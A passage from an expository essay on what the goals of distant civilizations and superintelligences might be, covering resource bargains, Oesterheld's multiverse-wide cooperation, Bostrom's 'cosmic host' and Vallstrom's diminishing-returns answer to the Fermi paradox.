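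Bostrom and Lane start from the same instrumental goals but expect different behaviour. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence without serious rivals would probably spread in all directions. Lane expects few colonies, because they would make a civilization easier to find and might become its enemies. We therefore can't predict even a civilization's outward behaviour without knowing how dangerous its neighbours are and how much matter it can use.

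Lane's point about transport does not apply to the Calculators, who could work out digits of pi around any star without sending anything home. His prediction assumes that civilizations have final goals that one planetary system can satisfy. His policy of destruction is also risky, because an attacker might miss hidden colonies or alert other civilizations.

A theory of watchers who hide is hard to test. Lane suggests checking whether the best-attested reports of unidentified flying objects match the behaviour he predicts, such as avoiding crowds, but secret military aircraft also avoid crowds.

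### What behaviour reveals about goals

Suppose we see a distant civilization gathering matter, and we had thought its goals equally likely to be humanlike or completely alien. If 99 per cent of civilizations with humanlike goals gather matter and 95 per cent of those with alien goals do, our observation raises the probability of humanlike goals only from 50 to 51 per cent. We would learn more from seeing what the civilization made with the matter.

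Shared means can also create conflict between goals that would otherwise be compatible. If the civilization that counts the sand on its own beaches wants to be ever more certain of its count, it has a use for the next star system, which its neighbour wants to turn into paperclips. It might even want to remove the neighbour as a possible threat, although the neighbour has no interest in sand.

However, the paperclip makers have more to gain from extra matter than the sand counters do. An extra galaxy might reduce the sand counters' chance of a miscount from one in a trillion to one in a quadrillion, while the paperclip makers could fill the same galaxy with paperclips. A deal that gave the sand counters secure borders and the paperclip makers most of the matter would leave both with nearly everything they wanted.

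### Bargains over matter

Two civilizations that want more resources can also gain from a deal. Suppose they both claim a region with 100 rocky planets and 100 gas giants. One makes paperclips and gets 3 units of value from each rocky planet and 1 from each gas giant. The other wants happy lives in software and needs hydrogen as fuel, so it gets 1 unit from each rocky planet and 3 from each gas giant.

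If they split both kinds of planet equally, each gets 50 × 3 + 50 × 1 = 200 units. If the paperclip makers take all the rocky planets and the other civilization takes all the gas giants, each gets 300. Either would get 400 from owning the whole region, so this trade reduces each one's regret from 50 to 25 per cent.

Civilizations can sometimes do better by combining their goals than by dividing resources. Suppose one civilization wants happiness, another wants mathematical discoveries, and they have 100 star systems between them. A system devoted to one goal is worth 1 unit to the civilization that holds it and nothing to the other, so an equal division gives each 50 units. If a system full of happy mathematicians is worth 0.8 units to each, filling all 100 systems this way gives each 80 units. This works whenever a combined system is worth more than 0.5 units to each civilization.

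No such gain exists if their goals are directly opposed. Suppose one civilization wants as many living beings as possible and the other wants as few as possible. If there are L living beings, the first values the outcome at L and the second at −L. Any change that benefits one harms the other by the same amount. They cannot even agree that war is wasteful, because each death is a loss to one and a gain to the other.

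*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld 2017) describes a milder conflict between a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples. They live in separate universes, and each has 100 tons of steel. If the steel makes paperclips and staples equally well, neither can gain from trading favours. But if they lived in the same universe, they could gain by not fighting. If a war destroyed 40 of their 200 tons and gave each an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 80 tons from war and 100 from peace.

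Directly opposed goals would be rare if civilizations' goals were random, since most pairs of random goals are about halfway between agreement and opposition. Opposed goals may be more common among evolved species that care about the same things. For example, humans and Babyeaters want opposite fates for the same children. Some bargains would require the parties to change their goals as well as their conduct, as in the Super Happy People's proposal that all three species alter themselves. A civilization that protects its final goals would accept such terms only if it expected to do even worse by refusing.

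### Cooperation without contact

Oesterheld argues that civilizations could cooperate even if they could never exchange signals. He starts from a game adapted from the writer Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating earns each of the other nineteen players $2, while defecting earns the player $5. Defecting pays better whatever the others do, but each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and only $5 if everyone defects.

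The players know that they reason in similar ways, so each can treat her own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. Hofstadter called cooperation on this basis superrationality. If a player's decision to cooperate raises the probability that each of the others cooperates by p, she expects to gain 19 × $2 × p = $38p. She gives up $5, so she should cooperate if p exceeds 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

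Oesterheld thinks we probably live in a universe or multiverse so large that it contains many agents who reason about such problems the way we do. He imagines an agent who cares only about reducing suffering, in a world where little suffering remains. It can either produce one more unit of value by its own standards or create a happy society with art and science, which would produce 100 units for distant agents who care about other things. Far away, an agent who loves art has a world full of interesting things and could relieve the suffering there with little effort. If the two reason alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other will help too. Oesterheld concludes that all the participants should maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's values.

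Civilizations that followed this advice would act as if they shared a goal, although each would adopt the sum only as a means to its own final goal. Such cooperation could also have cruel results. Oesterheld imagines twenty sadists who play the same game for hours of torture instead of dollars. They too do best by cooperating, which leads to more torture than if they had not.

An agent that wants to help distant civilizations needs to know something about their values. Oesterheld suggests starting with human values and asking which of them biological and cultural evolution would also produce elsewhere. Only values that concern distant events matter here. People think about distant events more abstractly than near ones, and he expects many other evolved species to do the same, since a civilization must both plan far ahead and attend to its immediate surroundings. In studies he cites, people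 supported policies mainly when they expected those policies to make a future society more caring and moral. He is reasonably confident that many extraterrestrials want to satisfy the preferences of some other agents.

Oesterheld also considers whether the values of evolved civilizations form small, separate clusters or fill a continuous region. If they form clusters, an agent that guesses another civilization's values slightly wrong may help nobody. In a continuous region, the agent would still help a slightly different species. He suspects that many of the gaps between clusters on Earth result from its particular history. Few people combine the moral views of the Bible with those of the Quran, but on another planet the Bible's authors might have required fasting during Ramadan. If he is right, a guess is more likely to help someone, but civilizations' goals are also more varied than the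 clusters on Earth suggest.

Many philosophers reject superrationality because they think a decision should depend only on what it causes. They hold that each player should defect, since her choice has no effect on the others. Gloor (2017), in *Multiverse-wide cooperation in a nutshell*, emphasizes that the agents must also expect similar payoffs from their options. A young species and an ancient one that controls a galaxy may not meet this condition. A superintelligence might also know so much about other minds that its own choice gave it no further evidence about them. Researchers now call the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview*. The center does not currently treat it as a research priority.

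### The cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that powerful civilizations may already have common norms. The cosmic host is his term for the being or beings whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. It might include galactic civilizations, gods, or the operators of a simulation we live in. Bostrom thinks the host probably exists, partly because an infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilizations.

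Members of the host might develop the same preferences. For example, societies with AI advisers might all come to share certain values, or nearly all alignment failures might produce machines with similar goals. Members might instead keep different goals and still coordinate, as countries with different interests do when they accept the Geneva Convention. Even members who could never meet might coordinate by predicting each other's choices and adjusting their own. Members might behave alike in all these cases, but their final goals would have converged only if they had come to share preferences.

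Bostrom thinks newcomers would have reasons to respect the host's norms. The host might treat them better if they did. They might also have moral reasons, just as a traveller in a shared sleeping compartment should not close a window his companions want open just because he is the strongest. If there are moral truths, the host's members may know them better than we do. Bostrom therefore thinks we have reason to make any superintelligence we build a "good cosmic citizen" that cooperates with others, though it might still use some of its resources as it pleased.

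The host might care more about how cooperative and easily satisfied a newcomer is than about what the newcomer wants. Bostrom observes that humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. If misaligned machines tend to have competing goals that no amount of resources would satisfy, the host may hope that we solve the alignment problem. But if most of its members are misaligned machines that share one goal, they may prefer that we fail and build another machine like them.

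Bostrom allows that the members might be in conflict and have no common norms. Even if norms exist, we know of no message from the host, so we can only guess what they require. In regions the host cannot reach, the prudential argument depends on distant minds predicting one another, so it faces many of the same difficulties as Oesterheld's proposal.

The moral argument is also doubtful when the norms are bad. Travellers in a compartment have a say about the window because the draught affects them. A host made up of Babyeaters might agree that every newcomer should eat its children, but it isn't clear why their agreement or power would give us a moral reason to obey. Bostrom also leaves open how to weight each member's wishes. One vote per civilization might produce very different norms from one vote per joule of energy.

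### Wealth, safety and cooperation

Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, argues that old societies and advanced AIs would tend to be cooperative. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that we see no other civilizations although many seem likely to exist. Vallstrom starts with two hunters who depend on luck. Whoever finds food shares it, and the other does the same when their luck reverses, so both survive. Among the Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people, hunters of large game succeeded on average once every 37 hunting days in the wet season.

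Sharing works because extra food is worth much less to someone who already has plenty. Suppose the benefit of food is the natural logarithm of the amount. If a hunter with 100 units gives 10 to a hunter with 1 unit, the giver loses ln(100/90), or about 0.11, and the recipient gains ln 11, or about 2.4, which is more than twenty times as much.

Vallstrom counts returns as diminishing only if the benefit eventually grows more slowly than every root of the resources. A logarithm meets this condition, unlike the square roots in the earlier examples. With a logarithm, a civilization gains as much by growing from one star to a thousand as from a thousand to a million. If old societies and AIs have such preferences, they would have little reason to colonize whole galaxies, which could explain why we see no sign of them.

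Vallstrom predicts that cooperation increases with material safety and wealth. He points out that income per person has risen by about 1,400 per cent since the start of the industrial revolution, while humans seem to have become less violent and less racist. In one experiment, wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did. But he also cites contrary evidence. When one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result, the divider gives away a smaller share if the sum is larger. In some experiments, people become more willing to lie when they can gain more by it. The historical trend is hard to interpret because education, government and much else changed along with wealth.

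A more basic limitation of the argument is that returns diminish only for agents with certain goals. The Calculators could get as many digits from their millionth star as from their first. If just one civilization in a region wanted more without limit, selection during expansion would favour it over contented neighbours. Vallstrom replies that any AIs subject to evolution would face the same pressure to cooperate as living things. But that pressure comes largely from partners who can return favours or punish cheats, and a young species could do little to reward or punish an ancient civilization.

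He also infers that old societies are not utilitarians, because utilitarians would have come to Earth to relieve suffering. This assumes that such societies exist and could reach us. They might also have stayed away because they promised their neighbours not to interfere. Lane attributes the same lack of visible colonies to fear of attack, so from Earth we could not easily distinguish considerate neighbours from hostile ones in hiding.

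### Norms and final goals

Some norms might narrow civilizations' goals as well as their behaviour. A host could admit only newcomers with easily satisfied goals, or require them to make keeping agreements a final goal and let others inspect their minds. A young civilization might also design its successors to want what the norms require. These measures would still allow very different goals, since a civilization that keeps its promises and is content with one galaxy could fill it with forests or paperclips.

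Most bargains would restrict only behaviour. The trade in rocky planets and gas giants halved each side's regret without changing what either wanted. But if the paperclip makers later became able to seize the gas giants without losing anything, they could raise their total from 300 to 400 units by breaking the agreement, and would have no reason to keep it unless they also valued keeping their word.
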